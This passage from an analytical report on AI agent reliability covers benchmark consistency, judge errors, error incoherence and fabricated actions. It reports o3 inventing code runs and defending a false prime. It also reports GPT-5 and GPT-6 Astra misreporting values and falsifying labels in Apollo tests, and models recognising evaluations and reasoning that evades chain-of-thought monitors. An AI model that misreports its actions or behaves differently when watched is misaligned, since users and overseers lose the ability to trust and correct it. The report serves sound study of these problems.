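More capable models tended to break fewer safety criteria, with exceptions. Gemini 4 Carbon had the fourth-highest success rate but broke a safety criterion in 20.6 percent of attempts, the same share as GPT-6 Luna, which had the lowest success rate. The link with capability is also weaker among attempts that met every correctness criterion. GPT-6 Astra broke a safety criterion in 6.5 percent of those attempts and GPT-6 Luna in 7.9 percent, although GPT-6 Luna's correct attempts probably came from easier tasks. Across all models, 9.9 percent of correct attempts broke a safety criterion, and a user who checked only for correctness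 would have missed these violations.

Several of the safety criteria partly measure whether an answer is complete. Among the 20 tasks that the group plans to publish, the criterion that agents broke most often required a plan for collecting a child from school. Agents broke it in 79.5 percent of attempts, but an answer that never mentioned the child also counted as a violation. The researchers judge that an answer can break six of the ten most-broken criteria in that set just by leaving something out. The scores also give every violation the same weight, so they can't show whether the worst ones are becoming rarer, and harm in actual use also depends on many other factors.

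### Errors by the automated judge

GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the 12 models in the test, also served as the judge. Human annotators regraded 278 of its pass-or-fail decisions on individual criteria without seeing its verdicts, and they agreed with it on 89.9 percent. The judge was more often too strict than too lenient. Annotators confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but 64 of its 80 fails. On safety criteria, they confirmed 10 of 17 fails, so the true share of unsafe attempts may be lower than 15.7 percent.

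Koc and colleagues chose the sample to cover different kinds of criteria and verdicts, so its error rates don't apply directly to the whole benchmark. Human annotators also didn't grade complete attempts, which matters because one wrong decision out of as many as 13 can turn a success into a failure.

The judge can also distort measured consistency. In a separate check, Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail. If an agent does equally good work three times but the judge grades it differently, the benchmark records a mixed result. This raises pass@3, lowers pass^3 and makes the agent look less consistent than it is. If the judge always misreads a criterion, the agent seems to fail every time and looks more consistent than it is.

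### MacAgentBench's four attempts

*MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on an Apple desktop, avoids the problem of inconsistent judging. According to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents*, a script inspects the final state of the machine and always grades the same result the same way. The 676 tasks involve 25 applications. A typical task is to read a version number in one application, look up its release year in a web browser and set a reminder in a third.

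The best setup, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, succeeded on 73.7 percent of first attempts. Over four attempts, it succeeded at least once on 85.2 percent of tasks and every time on 58.6 percent, so about 27 percent of tasks had mixed results. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, it would have succeeded at least once on 99.5 percent of tasks and every time on 29.5 percent, leaving 70 percent with mixed results.

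That is almost the same share of mixed results as GPT-6 Astra had on ShellBench, which suggests that ShellBench's judge was not the main cause of the mixed results there. The comparison is loose, since the two tests used different tasks, models and numbers of attempts. The Mac tasks are also less varied than their number implies, because the researchers wrote 169 by hand and made four versions of each by rewording the instructions and changing details.

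Some of the failures on the Mac tasks were also predictable. OpenClaw comes with ready-made recipes for common chores, and when a task matched one, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 89.4 percent of the time. On tasks without a recipe, most models did worse in OpenClaw than with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. A user who knows which recipes exist can give the other tasks to a person, just as the shop could send gift-card orders to its staff.

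### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Google DeepMind launched on 24 November 2026. The benchmark tests whether models answer very easy questions correctly every time. The researchers tested single answers without tools, rather than agents, so that the results would reflect the model alone. The benchmark therefore provides only indirect evidence about agents, which may need to make similar small judgements many times in a long task.

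The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three close variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One question shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

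Under the main score, family pass^4, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The score therefore combines consistency between identical runs with robustness to small changes in the request, two parts of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues measured separately. Its counterpart, family pass@4, measures whether the model can solve the family at least once.

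The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on one attempt and scored 100 percent on family pass@4, but they averaged 85.8 percent on family pass^4. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent on family pass^4, and the weakest of all 18 models scored 18.6 percent.

Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two family scores the Family Reliability Gap, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The 12 models in the main comparison all had a family pass@4 between 98.5 and 100 percent, but their family pass^4 ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent. This is clear evidence that models can be nearly equal in capability on a set of tasks and still differ greatly in reliability.

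A model can have a low family score even if it rarely gets easy questions wrong. Faisal reports a 97.8 percent success rate on one attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra. If its errors were spread evenly over all the questions, it would answer 16 in a row correctly 0.978¹⁶, or 70 percent, of the time. Its actual score was 22 points higher, so its errors too were concentrated on certain families.

Human raters also made mistakes on these questions, averaging 90.8 percent on one attempt, according to Faisal. The researchers kept an original question only if at least three of four raters got it right. The best models were probably more accurate than the raters on single attempts, although the raters' figure covers only the original questions.

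Misread pictures accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The scores are more informative about an agent that works from screenshots than about one that processes refunds through a database.

### The claim of progress over six months

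Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says leading models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months, but gives no scores to support this. Faisal reports success rates or family scores for five named models (GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2). TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates all five releases between 9 and 18 November, so these scores can't show what changed over six months.

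Even with older scores, the way the researchers chose the questions would make progress hard to judge. In May and June 2026 they tried each candidate question four times on five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once.

Choosing questions that older models failed favours newer models, so a rise in scores would overstate their progress. For example, if an old model and a new model each always fail 2 percent of easy questions, but not the same ones, a benchmark made up only of the old model's failures would score the old model at zero and the new one at 100 percent, even though they are equally reliable on easy questions in general. The real bias is smaller, because the researchers could include a question after a single error by any of five models, and they then added variations.

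### Consistency from one generation to the next

A benchmark that followed pass@k and pass^k over several generations of models would help show whether reliability keeps up with capability on fixed tasks. The gap between the two scores would still need careful reading. If a task has a success rate of p and the attempts are independent, the gap for three attempts is

pass@3 − pass^3 = 3p(1 − p)

This is 48 percentage points when p is 20 percent, 75 points when it is 50 percent and 27 points when it is 90 percent. As agents get better at a task, the gap widens until they succeed half the time and then narrows, even if nothing else about their behaviour changes. For a whole benchmark, the gap is the average of 3p(1 − p) over its tasks. It is one and a half times the chance that two attempts at the same task end differently, which for GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench was 17.5 percent.

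ShellBench has had only one round of tests, between 7 and 20 November 2026, so it shows no trend over time. The closest it comes to comparing generations is Claude Opus 5.5 against the newer Claude Fable 5.2, which TecAdmin describes as Anthropic's new top model. The failure rate on one attempt was 53.0 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 38.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, a reduction by a factor of 1.39. The share of groups with at least one failure in three attempts was 70.6 percent and 53.0 percent, a reduction by a factor of 1.33. On this comparison, consistent success improved almost as much as average success. But Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per word of output, so the difference may come from using a larger or more expensive model rather than from progress between generations.

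The Princeton study covers a longer period and is less encouraging. Between its least and most accurate agents, the chance that two runs of the same task end differently fell much more slowly than the failure rate. The two results are compatible, because an agent that repeatedly fails a task counts as consistent in the Princeton measure, but this does not raise its pass^3 score.

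## Whether errors become more random as models grow and reason longer

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured what share of models' error is random, meaning that it varies between runs instead of recurring on every one. This share grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In larger models, it was lower on easy questions but tended to be higher on the hardest ones. Total error fell as models grew, so a larger random share does not mean that larger models fail more often on the same tasks.

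### Bias, variance and incoherence

Bias is error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is error that changes. Hägele and colleagues use a standard statistical formula to separate them, and define incoherence as variance's share of the total:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

On a pass-or-fail task, count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If an agent succeeds with probability p, its error is 1 − p. Its average outcome is p, which falls short of a perfect 1 by 1 − p, so bias² is (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p). Averaged over all tasks, the two refund agents with 80 percent success have equal error but very different incoherence:

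| | Fixed-fault agent | Random-fault agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 20% | 20% |
| Bias² | 20% | 4% |
| Variance | 0% | 16% |
| Incoherence | 0% | 80% |

For pass-or-fail tasks, incoherence is the chance that a model that fails a task would succeed on another try. After failing a ShellBench task, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on its next attempt 23 percent of the time, so its incoherence there was 23 percent.

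Incoherence can rise while an agent gets better. If the random-fault agent improved to 99 percent success on every task, its error would fall from 20 to 1 percent, but its incoherence would rise from 80 to 99 percent. An agent that gave the same wrong answer every time would have an incoherence of zero.

On multiple-choice questions, variance also includes switching between different wrong answers. The main results for these questions use a related formula that compares probability distributions, and the squared-error version showed the same trends.

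### Longer reasoning

In summer 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all far behind the leading models of late 2026. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (57 subjects), and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether a model would resist being switched off. The researchers also ran agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Each agent had a command line, up to 250 messages and an hour per task, and the researchers scored every unit test (a small automatic check of the code) separately. They collected at least 30 answers to each question and at least 30 runs of each task.

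On every set, incoherence was higher on questions and tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. A commenter on LessWrong called this trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but those mistakes could be systematic. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge may give the same wrong answer every time. Lower accuracy alone also doesn't explain the result on SWE-bench, where total error rose along with incoherence. If an agent had the same chance of success on every test, incoherence would equal that chance and would fall as the tests got harder.

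Hard questions might cause both long reasoning and inconsistent answers, which would explain why the two occur together. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each GPQA question and SWE-bench task into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher incoherence.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what this comparison proves. A long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. In that case, the pattern would come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

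Studies of coding agents raise similar doubts about whether length causes failure. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 failed repairs on SWE-bench Verified and classed 63.7 percent of the longest quarter as collapses, compared with 21.7 percent of the shortest quarter. But some agents probably ran longer because they were already struggling. In 10 to 11 percent of failures at every length, the agent found a nearly correct fix and then spoiled it. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 agent runs, in which the link between longer runs and failure reversed once they controlled for difficulty.

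On GPQA, a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, whereas spontaneous long reasoning was associated with more incoherence. These results give an employer no reason to cut reasoning budgets to make an agent more consistent. An unusually long run for a given task is still a useful warning that another run might end differently, whatever the cause.

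### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of size by comparing models within the Qwen3, Gemma3 and Llama3 families. They grouped questions by how long one Qwen3 model reasoned about them, and used this as a measure of difficulty because accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning. GPQA's own difficulty labels, however, did not predict reasoning length well. In Qwen3, both bias and variance fell as models grew. Variance fell faster on easy MMLU questions, so incoherence fell there, but it rose on the hardest group because bias fell faster. Gemma3 showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Llama3 did not.

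Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Larger networks got closer to the minimum, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

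RobertM (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper's abstract emphasises these increases selectively. He points out that in Gemma3, incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the fifth. One of the paper's authors replied that two of the three kinds of evidence on size show a clear increase. Those two are the small transformers and a survey in which 15 people listed and ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence or coherence. But the survey asked how well an entity's behaviour fits a single goal, not what share of its error comes from variance. The third kind of evidence, from actual language models, is mixed, as the author acknowledged.

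### A growing share of a shrinking total

Princeton's results on GAIA allow the same calculation for agents with tools. Half the chance that two runs of a question end differently is the variance, and the rest of the failure rate is bias²:

| Agent | Error | Variance | Bias² | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.1% | 5.0% | 82.1% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.2% | 12.5% | 24.7% | 34% |
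| Most accurate agent | 20.8% | 5.0% | 15.8% | 24% |

Between Claude 3 Haiku and the most accurate agent, systematic error fell by a factor of five while random error stayed the same, so incoherence quadrupled even though failures became far less frequent. GPT-5.5 had more random error than Claude 3 Haiku even in absolute terms. These agents differ in much more than size, and Claude 3 Haiku ran with random word selection turned off, a setting that reasoning models don't allow. Still, on this fixed set of questions, the gain in accuracy came from reducing systematic failures.

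The same distinction helps explain an apparent contradiction in later work. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with size on Hägele and colleagues' own raw data. Both trends can hold at once. If a model's chance of success on every question rises from 60 to 90 percent, the chance that two runs end differently falls from 48 to 18 percent, but incoherence rises from 60 to 90 percent. An employer choosing an agent for a fixed set of tasks would usually care more about the fall in disagreement. (Princeton found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so disagreement doesn't always fall with size either.)

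Graham and colleagues also object that a model's answers may vary because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options, not because the model is incoherent. They wrote 175 questions intended to exclude both explanations, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another model then sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means complete agreement.

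This objection is strongest for the questions about safety-related attitudes. In an example that Hägele and colleagues picked for its high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 kept switching between two answers to a question about being disconnected. The objection is weaker for GPQA, where each question has one correct answer and a model able to find it should give it every time. Graham and colleagues' test also covers short, clear questions, so a low score on it doesn't show that a model would be steady over a long task.

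### Industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of very capable systems may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. People will give such systems longer tasks, which bring more incoherent errors, and larger models don't reliably remove the incoherence. They imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

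Hägele and colleagues make an exception for goals that developers train in by mistake. If training rewards a refund agent for closing cases quickly, a more capable agent might close them more consistently without helping the customer. This bias would remain as other errors shrank. They therefore argue for relatively more research on badly chosen training goals and on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it.

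RobertM objects that the share of a model's error that is random is a poor guide to danger. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is random, but the total is so small that the model could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a coauthor of the paper replied that this would still be better than the reverse, because the model would be less likely to pursue an unintended goal consistently over time or across copies.

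RobertM also says the paper assumes that no model behaves well under testing while planning to do otherwise. The author replied that such a model would consistently produce an unwanted outcome, which the measure counts as bias. That is true once the model acts on its plan, but during a test it might make only harmless, scattered mistakes. Neither the exam questions nor the software repairs were designed to expose hidden plans.

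Another author conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. The team revised the accompanying blog post, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence".

The experiments support the narrower claim that errors are less repeatable on longer tasks. Applying this to systems far more capable than those of 2025 means extrapolating a long way from mixed results on model size. Like a success rate, the measure also doesn't account for severity, so finding out whether random failures will be serious enough to resemble industrial accidents requires records of actual accidents.

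### Voting and other remedies

Repeating a task and combining the answers reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues tested this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, which they averaged in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, so averaging eight answers left about an eighth of it, while bias stayed the same.

A majority vote has a similar effect on the refund agents. With three independent votes on each refund, the random-fault agent's success rate rises from 80 to 89.6 percent, and with five it rises to 94.2 percent. The fixed-fault agent stays at 80 percent however many times it votes. Voting can lower the success rate on tasks where an agent is usually wrong. If an agent has a 40 percent chance of correctly approving or refusing a refund, a vote of three lowers that to 35.2 percent.

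Agents often behave consistently even when they are wrong. Across 8,000 runs by four models, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents were right 82 to 87 percent of the time on tasks where they followed at most two different sequences of actions, and only 41 to 65 percent of the time where they followed four or more. But on hard tasks, the scoring marked 52 of the 61 consistent combinations of model and task as wrong, and the paper classifies about 70 percent of those as genuine errors. Agreement between runs is therefore least trustworthy on hard tasks, where an employer most needs a check. Asking a different model may not help much either, since Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that larger models, even from different companies, increasingly make the same errors.

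Dealing with systematic errors requires changing the agent's instructions or training, or having a person take over the affected tasks. But they are easier to find than random errors, because a test that triggers one will trigger it again.

Random errors may also have causes that developers can fix. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines 515 model-task combinations in which some runs succeeded and others failed, and attributes many of the failures to agents straying from the tools that successful runs typically use. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests, without testing it, that many incoherent errors occur because a model loses track of information from early in a long task. If so, repeating the key instructions just before an important decision should prevent these errors.

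Voting is hardest to use where agents act on the world, because an agent usually can't undo its actions and start again. If a shop ran an agent three times and each run issued a refund, the customer would get three refunds. The shop would need to have the agent decide several times without access to the payment system, compare the decisions, and issue the refund only once.

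## Fabricated actions in reasoning models from o3 to the models of 2026

A fabricated action is an agent's claim to have done something, such as running code, that it did not do. It counts the same as any other failure in success rates and pass^k, but it is worse for an employer. If a refund agent reports that a payment didn't go through, an employee can send it again, but if the agent reports the refund as paid, nobody looks at it until the customer complains.

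OpenAI's o3 became known in April 2025 for claiming to have taken actions it had not taken. In OpenAI's tests, the rate of such claims fell steeply with GPT-5 that August and fell again with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Results between those two releases were mixed. OpenAI changed its tests during this period, so the published figures can't show whether the fall was steady.

### Transluce's conversations with o3

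Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, tested a pre-release version of o3 and published the results in April 2025 as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. They gave the model no tools, so it could not run code. Any claim that it had run code was therefore false, even if its answer was right.

People held some of the conversations, and in others a second language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, played a user who tried to draw out false claims about actions. The group collected more than a thousand conversations in total and used language models to search them for fabrications. In some, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and to have copied the results into its answer.

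In one exchange, a user asked o3 for a random prime number and then questioned its answer. o3 claimed to have checked the number with a program and showed what it presented as the program's output. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, o3 still maintained that it had run the program and blamed a copying error. When the user asked for the original prime, o3 replied that it had closed the program and the number was gone.

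When a user checked a doubtful report by asking o3 whether it had really done the work, o3 could give a second false report, more detailed than the first.

Chowdhury and colleagues found the same behaviour in two earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than its GPT models, which answer without long reasoning. But the simulated user was trying to provoke false claims, so the results can be used to rank models but don't show how often ordinary users encountered the problem.

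### False facts are a different measure

The most quoted figures on o3's honesty come from OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the developer's report on the models' safety tests. The card covers two tests of factual knowledge: SimpleQA, which has 4,000 short questions on many subjects, and PersonQA, which has questions about people. Neither test includes questions about the model's own actions.

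Willison (2025) reproduced OpenAI's PersonQA results. The last two columns here follow from them, on the assumption that both rates are shares of all questions:

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither | Wrong among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The hallucination rate doubled from o1 to o3, but o3 also answered 29 percentage points more of the questions, which added 12 points of correct answers and 17 points of wrong ones. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more accurate and more inaccurate ones, but said it needed more research to understand the result. The extra questions were probably harder than those o1 answered, so the higher share of wrong answers doesn't prove that o3 was less accurate on the questions both models answered.

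Willison doubted that the PersonQA result deserved the dozens of headlines it got, since OpenAI had shared little about how PersonQA works. The result is also weak evidence about agents, because how many facts a model knows about people doesn't determine whether it will truthfully report a failed search or invent a search it never ran.

### The fall from o3 to GPT-5

In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported finishing tasks it hadn't finished and invented past experiences. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the agent could not remove, such as a missing network connection. In others, OpenAI switched off a tool, made it return errors, or removed something the request depended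 on, such as an image.

OpenAI then tested the reasoning version of GPT-5 against o3 in similar situations. One test removed every chart from a set of questions about scientific charts, so any description of a chart was invented. OpenAI also ran an automatic monitor over the models' reasoning text (the chain of thought) in a large set of conversations representative of normal ChatGPT use. The monitor flagged replies that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

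*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a different kind of test, which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, ran before GPT-5's release. The researchers gave the model a goal in its opening instructions and recorded whether it reported a false value. They then audited the report to see whether the model stood by it. In some runs, they added a sentence that pushed the goal more strongly.

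| Share of runs or replies that were deceptive | o3 | GPT-5 | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | OpenAI, the developer |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | OpenAI, the developer |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | OpenAI, the developer |
| Typical ChatGPT conversations | about 4.8% | about 2.1% | OpenAI, the developer |
| False value, ordinary goal | 0% | 3% | Apollo Research |
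| False value, strongly pushed goal | 1% | 21% | Apollo Research |

OpenAI's coding, tool and image tests are unusually useful for separating reliability from capability because they set impossible tasks. Every agent fails these tasks, so the rate of false reports shows how often an agent doesn't admit failure. On most other tests, false reports become rarer simply because an agent fails less. If a refund agent falsely reports success in half of its failures, cutting failures from 20 to 4 percent cuts false reports from 10 to 2 percent without making the agent any more honest.

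On those tests, deceptive answers fell by factors of about 3, 6 and 10. METR's 50 percent time horizon rose by a factor of only 1.5 between the same two models. The scales differ, so the numbers can't be compared exactly, but this is one of the clearest cases of an aspect of reliability improving at least as fast as capability.

It is less certain how far the improvement extends, because OpenAI tested GPT-5 in the kinds of situations it had trained the model on. In typical conversations, where most requests contain no trap, the rate fell by a factor of 2.3. The gain was smaller still on AbstentionBench, a benchmark that outside researchers built from unanswerable and badly posed questions. GPT-5 declined 53 percent of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44 percent for o3.

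GPT-5 did worse than o3 on this test, though Apollo Research notes that o3 was more deceptive on its other tests and on average. The result shows that a model can learn to admit that a tool is broken and still misreport a number when its instructions give it a reason to. GPT-5 also defended most of its false values. When its instructions pushed the goal strongly, it reported a false value in 21 percent of runs and stood by it under audit in 18 percent of runs.

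In a validation set, 81 percent of the replies flagged by the monitor for typical conversations were deceptive, and the monitor flagged 84 percent of all deceptive replies. It counted minor cases along with serious ones. Every type of deception became less common except one. GPT-5 more often decided not to cite sources when its instructions required it to, in many cases because it had no relevant source.

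GPT-5 also made fewer factual errors than o3, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the test. When the models wrote long answers to open-ended questions, OpenAI found less than a fifth as many errors with GPT-5 as with o3. On SimpleQA's short questions, wrong answers fell only from 46 to 40 percent.

### Mixed results between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5

The decline did not continue in every respect with the next models. In its card for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, OpenAI repeated its checks for deception on representative conversations and added two categories for behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1: asking for unnecessary confirmations, and using a calculator tool to avoid having to cite sources. A list made for o3 would not have included either, so the rate measured on an old list can fall while new kinds of deception appear.

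A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported that some kinds of deceptive behaviour were more common than with GPT-5.4 and others less common. Fabricated facts appeared to have increased, but OpenAI suspected that part of the increase came from its own software, which removes details that could identify users before conversations are analysed. Names or numbers in a model's reply can then seem to come from nowhere.

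OpenAI also tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as coding agents by having them continue from partway through records of its staff's work with agents, while another model simulated the tools' responses. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 in several categories, almost always in minor ways. For example, it more often acted as though work already in the project was its own. This can make an agent's report false even when the code works, and a reviewer who reads that the agent wrote and tested a function may skip checking one that nobody tested.

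GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had the same rate of serious misbehaviour, 0.01 percent. The evidence therefore suggests that progress on minor misreporting reversed slightly between the two models, with no sign of a reversal in severe cases. It doesn't suggest a return to o3's rates, though OpenAI did not include o3 in these comparisons.

### GPT-6 Astra and its cheaper relatives

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, misled users much less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The coding test counts misleading final reports, including false claims to have completed an action, verified a result, had access to a tool or kept work running in the background. The search test gives the model a task that normally needs a web search, disables the search tool and counts final answers that don't mention this. At the highest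 reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misled the user four times as often as GPT-6 Astra on the coding test and ten times as often on the search test.

Three weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper and less capable model than Astra, and tested it on slightly updated versions of the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol misled users nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol on the coding test and nearly 16 times as often on the search test. Among the smallest models, GPT-5.6 Luna misled users more than three times as often as GPT-6 Luna on the coding test and nearly three times as often on the search test. GPT-6 Sol improved this much despite being less capable than Astra, which is further evidence that honest reporting depends more on how a developer trains a model than on how capable it is.

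OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the rates it measured are higher than users would see. It also left out the instructions against deception that it normally gives models in its own products. A refund agent that a company builds without similar instructions may be closer to the test conditions than ChatGPT is.

The improvement was smaller in a simulation based on ordinary work. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's records. The monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, such as overstating confidence or claiming more success than the agent had achieved, in 19.46 percent of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and still flagged it in 13.62 percent, about one in seven, for GPT-6 Astra. Flags for deception and concealing uncertainty were among those that fell.

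The largest difference came from an outside test by Apollo Research, which had the models label data in a simulated study of AI welfare. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000, a rate about 200 times lower. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. But after some of its falsifications, Astra repeated the false claim to a person or withheld a correction, much as o3 had defended its prime number.

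Apollo's researchers did not regard these low rates as substantial evidence of the model's general behaviour. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought included the possibility that it was being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent. A model that recognises a test may report more honestly during it than in real use. OpenAI's simulation used real tasks partly to avoid this problem, but Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

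Methods for detecting fabrication have also become less effective. The figures for typical conversations with o3 and GPT-5 relied on reading the models' chains of thought, which often revealed that a model had not done what it claimed. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to write such revealing text. OpenAI's monitor also examines actions and final answers, and a record of tool calls is enough to show that a model did not run code it claimed to have run. The record is less useful when a model claims to have considered an option or checked an argument, because those steps leave no trace outside the reasoning.

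### Whether the fall is steady

The comparisons between successive OpenAI models point in different directions:

| Models compared | Date of the newer model | Change in false or deceptive reports | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | Large fall on impossible tasks, rise in one outside test | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Mixed, with a possible rise in fabricated facts | OpenAI |
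| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Fall by a factor of 4 on coding and 10 on search | OpenAI |

These results can't be combined into one trend without rates for all the models on the same tasks. The GPT-5 card gives coding deception as a percentage of impossible tasks, while the comparison for GPT-6 Astra uses tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke dishonesty and gives only a ratio to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra was far more honest than GPT-5 if GPT-5.6 Sol was about as honest as GPT-5, but if false reports had become four times as common between those two earlier models, a fourfold fall would only have restored the level of August 2025. Given the mixed results for GPT-5.5, it is unsafe to assume that honesty did not decline between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

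All three comparisons also cover only OpenAI's models, and OpenAI took most of the measurements itself. The company had reason to focus on this problem after the criticism of o3, and the trend may be different for other developers' models.

### Rewards for answers that nobody can check

The leading explanation for fabricated actions is that training rewards them. Reasoning models learn largely by trial and error, earning a reward when a grader accepts the final answer. OpenAI says a model may learn to be overconfident, cheat or trick a fallible grader, even when its reasoning shows doubt, because attempts that pass earn a high reward.

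Suppose an agent in training tries to issue a refund while the payment system is down. An honest report scores 0 because the refund didn't happen. A false report of success scores 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if the grader catches it. If the grader catches nine in ten false reports, they score 0.1 on average, more than an honest report, so training pushes the agent towards false reports. If an honest report of the fault scored 0.5, a false report would score higher on average only if the grader accepted it more than half the time.

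OpenAI changed the rewards for GPT-5 to favor honesty, and false reports fell. This makes the reward scheme the best supported of the proposed causes, but the comparison was not a controlled experiment, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways. Rewarding honesty could also suppress a habit that had another cause. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one model the same way, except that only one is rewarded for admitting failure.

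Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made a broader argument about grading in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule a guess can't lose, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits ignorance. They propose telling models the penalty for errors in advance. A wrong answer would cost t / (1 − t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

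p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 75 percent, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure.

SimpleQA results in the GPT-5 system card show how much the ranking of models depends on the scoring rule. OpenAI reports that o4-mini got 24 percent of questions right and 75 percent wrong, so it declined about 1 percent. The small reasoning version of GPT-5 got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong and declined about 52 percent. o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher, but if right answers earned one point and wrong answers lost one, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the small GPT-5 model −4.

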